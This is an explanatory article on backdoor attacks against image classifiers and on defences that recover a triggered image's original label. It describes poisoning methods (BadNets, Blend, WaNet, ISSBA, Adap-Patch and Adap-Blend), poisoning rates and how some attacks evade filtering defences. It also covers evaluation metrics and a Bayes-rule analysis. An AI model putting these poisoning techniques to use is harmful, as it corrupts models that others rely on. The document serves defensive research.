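# Backdoor defences that recover the true label of triggered inputs

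## How poisoned training data plants a backdoor

A backdoor attack tampers with a machine-learning model so that it works normally on ordinary inputs but gives an answer the attacker chose whenever a particular pattern is present. In image classification, the attacker usually does this by adding a small number of doctored images to the training data. Most defences try to find those images or to stop the model from giving the attacker's answer. A smaller group attempts the harder task of recovering a doctored image's original class.

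*Backdoor Attacks and Defenses in Computer Vision Domain* (Abbasi, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) surveys attacks that edit a model's weights after training, compromise a shared pre-trained network, or flip single bits in a computer's memory. It still treats poisoned data as the standard and most heavily studied way to plant a backdoor.

### One truck, from training to test

CIFAR-10 is a benchmark of 50,000 small training photographs in ten classes, among them trucks and airplanes. Suppose an attacker takes one of the trucks, pastes a black-and-white square of 3 × 3 pixels into a corner, and changes the label from "truck" to "airplane". The square is the trigger. Airplane is the target class, the answer the attacker wants, and truck is the source class, the one the image came from. If $x$ is the photograph, $p$ the patch and $m$ a mask that equals 1 where the patch sits and 0 everywhere else,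 the triggered image is

$$\tilde{x} = x \odot (1-m) + p \odot m,$$

where $\odot$ means multiplication pixel by pixel. The attacker does the same to some frogs, ships and other images and puts them all back. The share of the training set that the attacker has altered is the poisoning rate.

Someone else then trains a classifier on the whole set in the usual way. On ordinary test photographs, it is about as accurate as one trained on clean data, so a routine accuracy check doesn't reveal the backdoor. But when the attacker photographs a new truck and adds the square to the image, the classifier labels it "airplane".

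An attacker can plant a backdoor with very few altered images. In *Label-Consistent Backdoor Attacks*, Turner, Tsipras and Mądry (2019) reproduced the basic patch attack on CIFAR-10 and found that 75 altered images were enough, a poisoning rate of 0.15%. In *Targeted Backdoor Attacks on Deep Learning Systems Using Data Poisoning*, Chen, Liu and colleagues (2017) reported an early experiment on face recognition in which they added 115 doctored portraits to a set of about 600,000. The resulting model identified more than 80% of triggered faces as the target person.

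### Who controls what

Papers differ in how much control they assume the attacker has. *Backdoor Learning*, an earlier survey by Li, Jiang and colleagues (2020), distinguishes cases by what the victim takes from a third party: a dataset, a training service, or a finished model. When the victim takes only a dataset, the attacker can change only the data, while the defender controls the training procedure, the choice of model and everything at test time.

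The threat model for label recovery assumes that the attacker alters the data and the defender controls training. The defender does not know which images the attacker altered, what the trigger looks like, or which class is the target. This is the easiest of the three cases for the defender, and the methods depend on the access it provides. A defender who holds the training set can ignore its labels, learn a different description of the images, or switch to another type of classifier, options that are mostly unavailable to someone who has only downloaded a finished model.

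*BadNets* (Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg, 2017), the original backdoor paper, assumed a more powerful attacker. In its scenario, a customer outsources training to a dishonest provider, who can change the training settings or even write the weights by hand. In practice the attack worked mainly by poisoning the data, so it also applies when the attacker can do only that.

### The attacks that keep coming up

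The truck above is an example of a poisoned-label attack (also called "dirty-label"), in which the attacker adds the trigger to images of other classes and relabels them as the target class. In a clean-label attack, the attacker alters only images that already belong to the target class and leaves their labels alone. *Invisible Clean-Label Backdoor Attacks for Generative Data Augmentation* (2026) gives the usual motive for clean-label attacks, which is that an image of a truck marked "airplane" looks wrong to anyone who inspects it, no matter how faint the trigger is.

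BadNets, the attack named after Gu and colleagues' paper, stamps a fixed patch on an image and changes its label. Gu and colleagues tried a single bright pixel and a small corner pattern on handwritten digits, then stickers on traffic signs. Their model classified a real stop sign near their office, with a yellow Post-it note on it, as a speed-limit sign with 95% confidence.

Blend, from Chen and colleagues, lays a second picture faintly over the whole image. The triggered image is $\alpha k + (1-\alpha)x$, where $x$ is the original image, $k$ is the key pattern and $\alpha$ is the blend ratio. They used a Hello Kitty cartoon and random noise as patterns, and a small $\alpha$ makes either one hard to see.

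*WaNet* (Nguyen and Tran, 2021) bends each image with the same small, smooth warping field instead of adding a pattern to it. Human inspectors misjudged 38.6% of the warped images, compared with 8.7% of patched ones. Some training images instead receive a slightly different, randomised warp and keep their true label, so that the network learns to respond only to the exact trigger warp. In the paper's settings, 10% of training images carried the trigger warp and the target label, and another 20% carried the randomised warp. Nguyen and Tran let the attacker run the training, but an attacker who can only alter the data can imitate both steps, because they only edit images and labels.

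The ISSBA attack gives every image its own trigger. In *Invisible Backdoor Attack with Sample-Specific Triggers*, Li, Li and colleagues (2020) trained an encoder network to hide the same short string in each image as invisible noise that varies with the image. They poisoned 10% of the training set. The attack was designed to evade defences that look for one pattern shared by all triggered images.

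The Label-Consistent attack of Turner and colleagues is the standard clean-label example. The attacker takes real images of airplanes, perturbs them slightly to make them hard for a separately trained classifier to recognise, adds the trigger, and keeps the label "airplane". A person still sees an airplane, so the poisoning is hard to notice, but according to *Clean-image Backdoor Attacks* (2024), clean-label attacks in general need a higher poisoning rate and still succeed less often.

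*Revisiting the Assumption of Latent Separability for Backdoor Defenses* (Qi, Xie and colleagues, 2022) introduces two attacks, Adap-Patch and Adap-Blend, built to defeat defences that separate poisoned from clean images by how a network represents them. The attacker puts the trigger on a batch of images but relabels only half of them in Adap-Blend and a third in Adap-Patch, leaving the rest with their true labels. The training images also carry weakened, varied pieces of the trigger, and the full-strength version appears only at test time. SPECTRE, a strong filtering defence, removed at least 96% of the relabelled images in each of six older attacks, but only 6.9% in Adap-Blend and none in Adap-Patch.

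All of these can run as all-to-one attacks, where every triggered image should get the same target class. In an all-to-all attack, the target class depends on the true class, so there is no single target. Gu and colleagues relabelled each triggered digit $i$ as $i+1$, and the network mislabelled more than 99% of triggered test digits as intended. To answer with the next digit, the network must still recognise the real one, so the backdoored model still represents the original label somewhere.

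### Why the classifier learns the trigger

An ordinary image classifier is discriminative: training adjusts it to predict the label from the image directly, without any model of what images look like. Concretely, training searches for parameters $\theta$ that minimise the average loss

$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \mathcal{L}(x_i, y_i, \theta),$$

where the loss $\mathcal{L}$ is large when the classifier gives the listed label $y_i$ a low probability. Nothing in this formula specifies which part of the image the prediction should rest on. For the doctored truck, the wheels and the cab all point to "truck" and so produce a high loss. The corner square appears on every relabelled image and almost nowhere else. A network that responds to the square lowers its loss on all the poisoned images at once and gives up nothing on the clean ones. Researchers call such a rule a shortcut.

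The best evidence for this account is a failed attack in which Turner and colleagues put the trigger on correctly labelled images of the target class and changed nothing else. The network could already classify those images from their content, and the trigger had little effect. Even with a quarter of the target class altered, the attack succeeded more than 50% of the time for only one of the ten classes. Once they made the images harder to recognise, poisoning 75 of them was enough to pass 50% on half the classes. The loss on the poisoned images stayed high throughout training when the trigger was removed, but with the trigger it was as low as on clean data or lower. So the network had not learned to recognise those images by their content.

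Making the images harder to classify helps the attack only up to a point. Turner and colleagues did this with random noise and found that a small amount strengthened the attack but a large amount made it ineffective. Their hypothesis, which seems right, is that a network trained on nearly featureless images learns to follow the trigger only when there is no other evidence of the class, whereas a working backdoor has to override strong evidence for another class.

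Traces of the shortcut are sometimes visible inside the network. Gu and colleagues found filters in the first layer of their digit classifier that responded specifically to the trigger, and three groups of neurons in their traffic-sign network that were active only when the sticker was present. Qi and colleagues mention that the trigger may produce a signal so strong that it overwhelms the others, or that the network may in effect have learned two nearly unrelated tasks. In either case, the image still contains evidence for the original class. A 3 × 3 patch covers 9 of the 1,024 pixels in a CIFAR-10 image, and the truck fills much of the rest.

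### Features, self-supervision and density

A neural network that classifies images first converts the pixels into a list of numbers, often a few hundred, that summarises the image. These numbers are the image's features. If we treat them as coordinates, each image is a point in a space, and images the network treats as similar lie close together. The last layer only divides this space among the classes.

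The features a network computes for a triggered truck image depend on how the network was trained. If the training used the poisoned labels, the features must help the last layer classify the image as an airplane, so they no longer group with those of other trucks. Qi and colleagues confirmed for six older attacks that the features of such images form a separate cluster from those of real airplanes.

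Self-supervised training avoids the false labels by using no labels. *An Embarrassingly Simple Backdoor Attack on Self-supervised Learning* (2022) describes it as relying on "supervisory signals from the data itself". SimCLR, a well-known method, makes two random crops or recolourings of the same photograph and trains the network to give both nearly the same features, while keeping the features of different photographs apart. The attacker's relabelling doesn't affect this training, and a truck with a small square still looks like a truck. *Backdoor Defense via Decoupling the Training Process* (2022) bases its defence on the expectation that poisoned images will be grouped with their source classes, and reports similar results with two other self-supervised methods in place of SimCLR.

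This is only an expectation, because the trigger is still in the pixels. A non-disruptive trigger leaves the image near its source class, but a disruptive one moves it away from all clean images. Attackers can also target the self-supervised training itself. A defender who downloads a feature network instead of training one has to trust whoever made it, which the threat model above doesn't cover.

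Two images can have nearly the same pixel values but very different features in a neural network. Saha, Subramanya and Pirsiavash (2020), in *Hidden Trigger Backdoor Attacks*, use this in a clean-label attack on networks that the victim fine-tunes. They change each pixel value in an image of the target class by at most 16, on a scale of 0 to 255, until its features resemble those of a triggered image from the source class. The altered image still looks correctly labelled, and the trigger never appears in the training data.

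The remaining idea is probability density, which measures how thickly data are packed around a point. The density of adult heights is high near the average and very low at two and a half metres. A generative classifier estimates how densely each class's images fill each region of feature space, then picks the class with the highest density at a new image's position. Estimating density from raw pixels is difficult because even a CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 values. In *Backdoor Defense through Self-Supervised and Generative Learning*, Sabolić, Grubišić and Šegvić (2024) therefore model each class in self-supervised feature space. They contrast this with most earlier defences, which modify discriminative training.

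### What a defence can aim for

In the earlier example of a stop sign with a Post-it note, suppose the classifier's only classes are stop signs, speed limits and warning signs. A defence that only detects triggered inputs will flag the photograph as suspicious, leaving the car without a reading of the sign. A defence that only removes the backdoor's effect will prevent the classifier from labelling the sign a speed limit, but the classifier could still label it a warning sign. The car needs a defence that recovers the original label, "stop".

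The literature has mostly pursued the first two aims. Abbasi and colleagues list a defender's typical objectives as detection, locating or reconstructing the trigger, repairing the model, and certification, which means proving that some restricted family of triggers cannot work. They don't list recovering the original label, though a good repair may also achieve that.

*The Victim and The Beneficiary* (2024) describes a defence that cuts the attack success rate, the share of triggered images from other classes that receive the target class, from above 95% for most attacks to around 1%. That is a strong result against the attacker, but the rate doesn't show which labels the other 99% received, so researchers also need to count how many triggered images get their original label.

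Recovery can also happen earlier, on the training images. The same defence uses semi-supervised learning, which trains on images with trusted labels and on other images whose labels it discards. This can restore the true labels of poisoned images. *Seal Your Backdoor with Variational Defense* (Sabolić, Grcić and Šegvić, 2025) builds its method around this recovery. The method treats every label in the dataset as possibly corrupted and infers the clean label as a hidden quantity.

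## What it means to recover a label, and how it is measured

Researchers test a defence by poisoning a dataset themselves, running the defence on it, and comparing the results with the original labels. Unlike a real defender, they know the original label of every triggered image.

Let $f$ be the defended classifier, $D$ a set of ordinary test images $x$ with correct labels $y$, $T(x)$ the same image with the trigger added, and $t$ the target class. The symbol $\mathbb{1}[\cdot]$ equals 1 when the statement in brackets is true and 0 otherwise. Clean accuracy is the share of ordinary test images that the classifier gets right:

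$$\text{clean accuracy} = \frac{1}{|D|}\sum_{(x,y)\in D}\mathbb{1}[f(x)=y].$$

The two measures for triggered images use only $D_{\neq t}$, the test images whose correct label is not the target class. The attack success rate (ASR) is the share of these that the classifier assigns to the target class once they carry the trigger. Recovery accuracy is the share that it assigns to their original label:

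$$\text{ASR} = \frac{1}{|D_{\neq t}|}\sum_{(x,y)\in D_{\neq t}}\mathbb{1}[f(T(x))=t], \qquad \text{recovery accuracy} = \frac{1}{|D_{\neq t}|}\sum_{(x,y)\in D_{\neq t}}\mathbb{1}[f(T(x))=y].$$

Relabelling accuracy applies to the training set. If a defence picks out a set $S$ of suspect training images and gives image $i$ the new label $\hat{y}_i$, and the image's original label was $y_i$, then

$$\text{relabelling accuracy} = \frac{1}{|S|}\sum_{i\in S}\mathbb{1}[\hat{y}_i=y_i].$$

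A defence can score well on this measure by flagging only a few easy images, so the score means little without the number of poisoned images the defence missed.

Papers use several names for recovery accuracy, including robust accuracy, utility recovery and attack recovery rate. Papers on purification, which cleans an image before the model classifies it, use other names, such as "poisoned sample accuracy" in *BDFirewall* (2025).

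### Two defences and 1,000 triggered images

Suppose researchers try two defences on the same 1,000 triggered images, none of them from the target class.

| | Target class | Original class | Another wrong class | ASR | Recovery accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Defence A | 5 | 930 | 65 | 0.5% | 93% |
| Defence B | 0 | 400 | 600 | 0% | 40% |

B has a perfect ASR, which is better than A's, but it misclassifies 600 images, compared with 70 for A. A's five "successful attacks" may not come from the backdoor, because a classifier trained on clean data also sometimes mistakes a ship for an airplane.

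A triggered image can't receive both the target class and a different original class, so ASR and recovery accuracy add up to at most 100%. A recovery accuracy of 93% therefore means an ASR of at most 7%, but an ASR of zero is compatible with any recovery accuracy.

Clean accuracy doesn't reveal the problem with B either, since B may classify ordinary images well. It does reveal when a defence lowers ASR by ruining the whole classifier. *SAGE* (Han, Atefi and colleagues, 2026) compared methods that delete suspect training images. Only one rival had a much lower ASR against backdoor attacks than the paper's own method, and it deleted so much data that the classifier's accuracy fell below 50%.

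### Where robust accuracy came from

*BackdoorBench* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2022) tested eight attacks against nine defences under common settings. It reported clean accuracy, ASR and robust accuracy, which it described as a new metric but which is the same as recovery accuracy. However, the list of common metrics in the 2025 survey by Abbasi and colleagues includes clean accuracy, ASR, detection rates and computational overhead, but no measure of recovery.

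In an extended version of the benchmark, Wu, Chen and colleagues (2024) measured how far the sum of ASR and robust accuracy falls below 100%. This gap is the share of triggered images that the model assigns to neither the attacker's class nor the correct one (65 images for defence A, 600 for B). Across many pairs of attack and defence, the gap grew with the number of classes, from CIFAR-10 (10 classes) to a traffic-sign dataset (43), CIFAR-100 (100) and Tiny ImageNet (200). They suggest that the correct class is harder to recover when there are more classes.

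Part of that gap would exist without a backdoor. The network in those tests, trained on clean data, reached 93.7% accuracy on CIFAR-10 but only 57.8% on Tiny ImageNet, so a defence that undid the attack completely would still leave a gap of about 42 points on Tiny ImageNet. The traffic signs are better evidence for the explanation, because the network classified them more accurately (98.1%) than it did CIFAR-10 images, yet the gap was larger. A recovery accuracy generally means little until we compare it with the same classifier's clean accuracy.

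The extended benchmark also has two combined scores. The defence effectiveness rate rewards a fall in ASR, and the robust improvement rate rewards a rise in recovery accuracy. Both subtract any loss of clean accuracy. The second is

$$\text{RIR} = \frac{\max(0,\ \text{gain in recovery accuracy}) - \max(0,\ \text{loss of clean accuracy}) + 1}{2}.$$

Suppose that the ASR in the example was 100% without a defence, and that neither defence reduces clean accuracy. The defence effectiveness rate is then 0.9975 for A and 1 for B, so B still ranks higher. The robust improvement rate is 0.965 for A and 0.70 for B. A defence that does nothing scores 0.5, so even 0.70 makes B look better than it is.

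### A defence built for recovery

Hu, Guan and colleagues (2025), in *Mind Control through Causal Inference*, made recovery the stated goal of a defence, MCCI, that doesn't use a generative classifier. They start from the idea of a confounder, a common cause of two things that makes them appear linked. Here the confounder is the attack, because the attacker changes both the image and its label. If $a$ records whether someone attacked the image $i$, a standard result in causal inference removes the false link:

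$$P(y \mid do(i)) = \sum_a P(y \mid i, a)\,P(a).$$

The notation $do(i)$ means that we set the image to $i$ ourselves, so the attack no longer influences it. They draw the practical lesson that a classifier should receive two inputs, the image and some indication of whether it carries a trigger.

MCCI therefore trains two networks together and combines their outputs in a final layer. The large network receives the image, and the small one receives the image's frequency spectrum, which describes how abruptly the pixel values change. The spectrum is used because many triggers leave high-frequency traces. The trigger is an easy pattern, so the small network learns it, and the combined prediction would improve little if the large network learned it too. At test time, the defender replaces every input's spectrum with that of a clean image, and the classifier then handles the input as if it were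 clean. The defender needs at least one image known to be clean for this step. Replacing the spectrum fixes $a$ at "not attacked" instead of averaging over it, so the method doesn't strictly follow from the formula that motivates it.

Hu and colleagues compared MCCI with four other defences that train on poisoned data. DBD is the decoupling defence that begins with SimCLR. ABL isolates the images a network fits fastest and makes the network unlearn them. ASD repeatedly sorts the data into trusted and untrusted pools. CBD trains one network to absorb the backdoor and a second to differ from the first. The table gives averages over six attacks, each with 10% of the data poisoned. The MCCI results are for the version that uses a single clean image.

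| Defence | ASR, CIFAR-10 | Recovery, CIFAR-10 | Recovery, ten-class ImageNet subset |
|---|---|---|---|
| MCCI | 3.1% | 81.4% | 63.0% |
| DBD | 4.7% | 78.7% | 59.0% |
| ABL | 7.0% | 78.9% | 43.1% |
| ASD | 2.1% | 63.1% | 48.8% |
| CBD | 30.5% | 48.0% | 36.2% |

(For MCCI on the ImageNet subset, the paper prints an average of 67.3%, but its six individual results average 63.0%.)

ASD has the lowest attack success rate (ASR) on CIFAR-10 but only the fourth-best recovery accuracy. Most of the shortfall in recovery comes from two attacks. Under ISSBA, which uses a different invisible trigger in each image, ASD has an ASR of 4.2% and a recovery accuracy of 12.6%.

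Hu and colleagues write that MCCI's recovery accuracy nearly equals its clean accuracy. This is roughly true on CIFAR-10 (81.4% against 84.7%), but not for every version of MCCI under ISSBA on the ImageNet subset. There, the version that averages the spectra of 100 clean images had a clean accuracy of 70.8% and a recovery accuracy of 28.2%. Its ASR was only 0.01%, so it almost always prevented the attacker's target label from being predicted, but still misclassified most triggered images. Those images still contained evidence of their true class, since DBD recovered 57.7% of the labels under the same attack, despite a much worse ASR of 10.9%.

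The main experiments left out the random cropping and flipping normally used in training. With both added, MCCI recovered the true labels of 91% to 93% of triggered CIFAR-10 images under each of four attacks. DBD was within about one percentage point of MCCI on BadNets and Blend but well behind it on WaNet and ISSBA.

The defence is weak against triggers that lack the usual high-frequency traces. When Hu and colleagues designed a smooth trigger of this kind, the attack success rate (ASR) rose to 99.3%. Fine-tuning on 25 clean images brought recovery back to about 75%, but the defender must know that those images are clean.

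### Which images to count

When an attack's target class is airplane, a triggered image of an airplane already has the target label, so classifying it as "airplane" would count as both a successful attack and a recovered label. CIFAR-10's 10,000 test images include 1,000 airplanes. If researchers count all 10,000, a perfect classifier with no backdoor has an attack success rate of 10%, and a classifier that labels every triggered image "airplane" has a recovery accuracy of 10%. Leaving out the airplanes reduces both figures to 0%.

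Some researchers include images from the target class when they calculate ASR. The formula in Abbasi and colleagues' survey uses the whole test set. Hu and colleagues report an ASR of 97.04% and a recovery accuracy of 12.27% for CBD against the Blend attack on CIFAR-10. These add up to more than 100%, which is possible only if some images count towards both, so the figures almost certainly include the target class.

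We can estimate what the recovery figure would be if images from the target class were excluded. Out of 10,000 images, 1,227 received their original label. At most 1,000 of those belonged to the target class, so at least 227 came from other classes. Only 296 images received any label other than the target, so at most 296 images from other classes recovered their original label. Recovery accuracy on the 9,000 images from other classes is therefore between 2.5% and 3.3%. By the same reasoning, the 10.00% recovery reported for the smooth trigger falls below 1% when target-class images are excluded.

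In an all-to-all attack, no test image needs to be left out. Gu and colleagues, for example, set the target for digit $y$ to $y+1$, which always differs from the original label. ASR is then the fraction of the full test set for which $f(T(x)) = y+1$, and recovery accuracy is the fraction for which $f(T(x)) = y$.

Clean-label attacks do not affect the test-time measures, because the attacker still adds the trigger to images from other classes at test time. But they change what relabelling accuracy means. The poisoned training images are real airplanes labelled "airplane", so the correct action is to keep the label. A defence that gives every suspect image a new label will damage this data, and one that never changes a label will reach 100% relabelling accuracy but leave the backdoor in place. The same applies to the triggered images in Adap-Blend and WaNet that keep their true labels. A fair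 evaluation of relabelling would report accuracy separately for the images whose labels the attacker changed.

### Training labels and test-time answers

Someone who submits a photograph of a truck to a classifier sees only the test-time answer. Correct labels in the training set help that person indirectly, through the model the defender trains on them next. The 2024 density method of Sabolić, Grubišić and Šegvić works this way, so its relabelling accuracy is an important measure. Sabolić and colleagues point out in their 2025 paper that many earlier defences only remove the labels of images that a rule of thumb marks as suspicious.

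Relabelling poisoned images can do more than deleting them, because a truck with a square in the corner and the label "truck" gives the network evidence that the square doesn't matter. But high relabelling accuracy doesn't guarantee recovery at test time. If an attacker poisons 5% of CIFAR-10, or 2,500 images, and a defence relabels 97% of them correctly, 75 are still mislabelled. In experiments by Turner and colleagues, 75 poisoned images were enough for a working patch attack.

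Whether the backdoor survives depends on which labels those 75 images have. If the labels are spread over many wrong classes, they add a little random noise to the training data. If all 75 are still labelled "airplane", they train the network to link the trigger to that class, although the 2,425 correctly relabelled images train it to ignore the trigger and probably outweigh them. Two defences with the same relabelling accuracy can therefore produce models with different ASRs, so researchers have to train a model and measure its ASR.

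Defences such as MCCI can recover the true label at test time without correcting any training labels. Iwahana, Yamasaki and colleagues (2025), in *Robust Backdoor Removal by Reconstructing Trigger-Activated Changes in Latent Representation*, start from a finished model and a small clean dataset. For each class, they calculate the smallest shift in the model's features that would push every clean image into that class. An unusually small shift suggests that the class is the attacker's target. They then fine-tune the model so that clean images keep their correct labels even after that shift, which trains it directly to recover the original class.

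### When the original label is in doubt

The original label is the one recorded for an image before researchers added the trigger. If the trigger is a faint pattern or a small patch, anyone looking at the triggered image would still choose that label, but this is less clear for other triggers.

Recovery accuracy may be low because the trigger hides the object, not because the defence is poor. The 3 × 3 square hides almost nothing, but a 20 × 20 patch in the middle of a CIFAR-10 image hides 39% of it and perhaps the whole truck. In a Blend attack, the photograph disappears entirely as the blend ratio approaches 1. The recorded label is still "truck", but no defence can recover that from the image. If nothing of the photograph is left and the nine possible source classes are equally common, guessing recovers 11% of the labels. Testing a classifier trained only on clean data on the same triggered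 images shows roughly how much damage the trigger does without any backdoor, although a classifier that has learned to ignore the trigger might do better.

A trigger can also be a meaningful object, such as the sunglasses, T-shirts and stickers used in attacks that Abbasi and colleagues describe. Sunglasses don't change the correct label in face recognition, but they add a second correct label in a general photo collection that has a class for sunglasses. Similarly, if the trigger is a small picture of an airplane in the corner of a truck photograph, "airplane" is partly correct, yet it counts towards ASR as a successful attack. The single original label still works if everyone agrees that the classifier should name the main object. Otherwise, researchers should avoid triggers that depict one of the classes.

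The hardest case is an image that people would label differently once the trigger is added. A few strokes can turn a handwritten 3 into an 8. If those strokes are the trigger and 8 is the target class, a person who sees only the altered image will read it as an 8, and a classifier with no backdoor will also predict 8. Recovery accuracy counts that prediction as wrong. For a dataset of digits this seems a mistake, and the label people give the altered image is the better standard.

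Suppose a sticker turns a 30 sign into an 80. The legal limit is still 30, so the car needs the original label. If the sticker is convincing enough, the image no longer contains that information, and the car would have to get it from somewhere else, such as a map.

### Recovery in vertical federated learning

In vertical federated learning, several organisations hold different information about the same people or objects and train a joint classifier without sharing their raw data. For example, an insurer might hold the labels, a clinic the health records, and a fitness-tracker company the activity data. The clinic and the tracker company each convert their part of a record into a list of numbers and send it to the insurer, whose model makes the prediction. A dishonest tracker company can plant a trigger in its numbers during training and use it again on live cases. The insurer can't exclude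 the company because the classifier needs everyone's input, so detecting the attack is of limited use and recovering the correct label matters more.

*Understanding Backdoor Vulnerabilities in Vertical Federated Learning* (Zhao, Lu and colleagues, August 2026) presents a benchmark for this setting with nine attacks, eight defences and five datasets with naturally divided features, including satellite images, heart recordings and vehicle data. The benchmark runs all methods with the same training settings and averages the results over all attacks and target classes.

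They measure "utility recovery" as the macro-F1 score on triggered test records, using the correct labels. For each class, an F1 score combines the share of the class's records that the model labels correctly with the share of the model's predictions of that class that are right. Macro-F1 averages these scores over the classes so that common classes don't dominate. It is similar to recovery accuracy but isn't a share of records, so it and ASR can add up to more than 100%. They also use macro-F1 to measure clean performance.

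Their main finding is that no tested defence preserved clean performance, suppressed the attacks and recovered correct predictions at the same time. On the vehicle data, the VFLMonitor defence cut ASR from 73.7% to 29.0%, but utility recovery also fell, from 35.7% with no defence to 31.8%. On the satellite images, only two of the eight defences had higher utility recovery than no defence, and the better one gained 1.6 points. Three of the eight are claimed to restore correct predictions. Zhao and colleagues suspect that the repairs fail because the detectors they depend on are unreliable.

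The benchmark includes records from the target class when it calculates ASR, so even a perfect classifier has an ASR of $1/C$ with $C$ classes. This is 50% on NUSWIDE, which has two classes. A classifier that gives every record the same answer also averages 50% over the two possible targets. The defence VFLIP probably did this on NUSWIDE, where its ASR was 50.00% and its clean performance and utility recovery were both 41.94%.

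Given that floor, one result on NUSWIDE comes close to meeting all three aims. Gradient noise, a generic defence that adds random noise to the training signals the insurer sends back, lowered ASR from 82.8% to 54.4%, raised utility recovery from 49.4% to 71.6%, and reduced clean performance by only about two points, to 75.9%. On the heart recordings, the same defence cut clean performance from 41.9% to 14.2%.

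## When Bayes' rule returns the original class from poisoned data

A generative classifier fitted to poisoned data can assign a triggered image to its original class without detecting the attack. Whether it does depends mainly on how strongly its features respond to the trigger. A short calculation gives the limit on that response, above which the classifier returns the attacker's target class instead.

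The classifier chooses the class

$$\hat{y} = \arg\max_y \; p(x\mid y)\,p(y).$$

Here $x$ is an image's features, $p(x\mid y)$ is the density of class $y$ at $x$, and $p(y)$ is the share of the training set labelled $y$. Bayes' rule divides $p(x\mid y)\,p(y)$ by $p(x)$ to get the probability of each class given the image. Since $p(x)$ is the same for every class, leaving it out doesn't change which class ranks highest.

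### The target class as a mixture

The defender has to estimate the densities from the labels in the dataset, including the false ones. After a simple poisoned-label attack, the images still labelled "truck" are all real trucks, so the density for that label stays correct. The images labelled "airplane" are now a mixture. If a fraction $\pi$ of them are triggered images from other classes, the density for the target label $t$ is

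$$\tilde{p}(x\mid t) = (1-\pi)\,p_t(x) + \pi \sum_{s\neq t} w_s\, q_s(x),$$

where $p_t$ is the density of real airplanes, $q_s$ is the density of triggered images from source class $s$, and $w_s$ is that class's share of the triggered images.

As a hypothetical example, consider CIFAR-10, which has 5,000 training images per class. Suppose an attacker poisons 10% of the training set by relabelling about 556 images from each of the nine source classes as airplanes. The airplane label then holds 10,000 images, half of them real airplanes, and each source label keeps about 4,444.

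If the features don't encode the trigger at all, a triggered truck looks like any other truck. All the images labelled "truck" are trucks, but only 556 of the 10,000 labelled "airplane" are. If no other class has images with similar features, the triggered truck's features are 10,000/556 = 18 times as likely under "truck" as under "airplane". The airplane label is more common, which reduces the ratio to 18 × 4,444/10,000 = 8, but Bayes' rule still returns the original class. Counting gives the same ratio, since 4,444 of the training images that look like this one are labelled "truck" and 556 are labelled "airplane".

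If the features instead isolate the trigger perfectly, the training images that look like this one are the 556 trucks with a square in the corner, all labelled "airplane". The density under "truck" is then zero, so Bayes' rule returns "airplane", the label the attacker chose.

### How visible the trigger can be

Most features fall between these extremes. To find the break-even point, split the features into a part $c$ that describes the content of the image and a part $b$ that responds to the trigger. Assume that the two are independent within each class, so that $p(x\mid y) = p(c\mid y)\,p(b\mid y)$. The content still favours "truck" by a factor of 18, and the trigger favours "airplane" by the factor

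$$\lambda = \frac{p(b\mid t)}{p(b\mid \text{truck})}.$$

The odds of "truck" against "airplane" are therefore $18/\lambda$ if the classifier treats all classes as equally common, and $8/\lambda$ if it uses the observed frequencies. It recovers the source class as long as the trigger is less than 18 times as likely under the target class as under the source class in the first case, and less than 8 times as likely in the second.

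The threshold rises quickly as the poisoning rate $\rho$ falls. With ten classes and equal numbers of poisoned images from each of the nine non-target classes, it is $0.9/\rho + 9$ for equal class frequencies and $0.9/\rho - 1$ for observed class frequencies.

| Poisoning rate | Triggered trucks in training | Break-even, equal frequencies | Break-even, observed frequencies |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 556 | 18 | 8 |
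| 5% | 278 | 27 | 17 |
| 1% | 56 | 99 | 89 |
| 0.15% | 8 | 609 | 599 |

A defender who knows that the classes are balanced at test time should use equal class frequencies, because the attacker has inflated the target class's frequency in the training data. The choice matters more when there are many classes. CIFAR-100 has 500 training images in each of its 100 classes, so poisoning 10% of the set raises the number of images with the target label from 500 to 5,500. The threshold is then about 109 with equal frequencies, but only 9 with the observed ones.

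An attacker who cares about a single source class can lower the threshold by taking all the poisoned images from it. At a poisoning rate of 5%, relabelling 2,500 trucks leaves 2,500 with their true label. Under the observed frequencies, a truck is then equally likely to have its true label or the attacker's label before the features provide any evidence of the trigger.

The assumption of independence helps the defender. Suppose one feature switches on for every triggered image and for a share $f$ of clean ones. A model that treats this feature as independent of content learns that it is on in slightly more than half of images labelled "airplane". With 10% poisoning and observed frequencies, this model recovers the label "truck" when $f$ is above 1/15, or about 7%. A more accurate model would also learn that the feature is always on in truck-like images labelled "airplane". It recovers the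 label only when $f$ is above 1/8, or 12.5%, so it fails in some cases where the cruder model succeeds.

The same calculation limits how far a trigger can move an image. Suppose clean images follow a bell curve with standard deviation $\sigma$ along some direction in feature space, and the trigger shifts each image by $d$ in that direction. At a typical triggered image, the shifted curve is $e^{d^2/2\sigma^2}$ times as high as the original. If the model captures both curves exactly, this ratio reaches a threshold of 8 at a shift of about two standard deviations, and a threshold of 89 at about three. Reducing the poisoning rate from 10% to 1% therefore adds only about one standard deviation to the shift that the classifier can tolerate.

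The size of the shift matters relative to the spread of clean data, so a tiny shift can be enough in a direction where clean images hardly vary. Wang, Kundu and colleagues (2023), in *Demystifying Poisoning Backdoor Attacks from a Statistical Perspective*, prove that if the clean data have no spread in some direction, a trigger that adds a constant shift of any size along it produces a successful attack, given enough training data and a flexible enough model. They suggest that this explains why invisible triggers work, since images fill only a small part of the space of possible pixel values. In a simulation with two bell-shaped classes and 20% poisoning, the backdoor worked best when the shift was at right angles to the line between the class centres, which was also the direction in which the data varied least.

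### A perfect density model keeps the backdoor

The product $p(x\mid y)\,p(y)$ is the joint density of image and label, so a generative classifier that estimates it perfectly from poisoned data picks the most common label at $x$ in those data. A perfect discriminative classifier picks the same label, so modelling the images gives no protection by itself. If a generative classifier recovers more true labels than a discriminative one, the reason must be its features or how its estimates differ from the poisoned distribution.

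Wang, Li and Wong (2026), in *DSA*, write out what the ideal classifier learns, in order to design an attack that exploits it. For an attacker who poisons images at random from all classes, the probability of the target class is

$$P(t\mid x) = \frac{(1-\rho)\,p(x)\,P_{\text{clean}}(t\mid x) + \rho\, q(x)}{(1-\rho)\,p(x) + \rho\, q(x)},$$

where $p$ is the density of clean images and $q$ is the density of triggered ones. If the features are blind to the trigger, $p$ and $q$ are equal, and a truck gets the target class with probability $\rho$, here 10%. (The earlier example gives one in nine because its attacker leaves the airplanes alone.) Where clean images are absent, $p(x)=0$ and the probability is 1.

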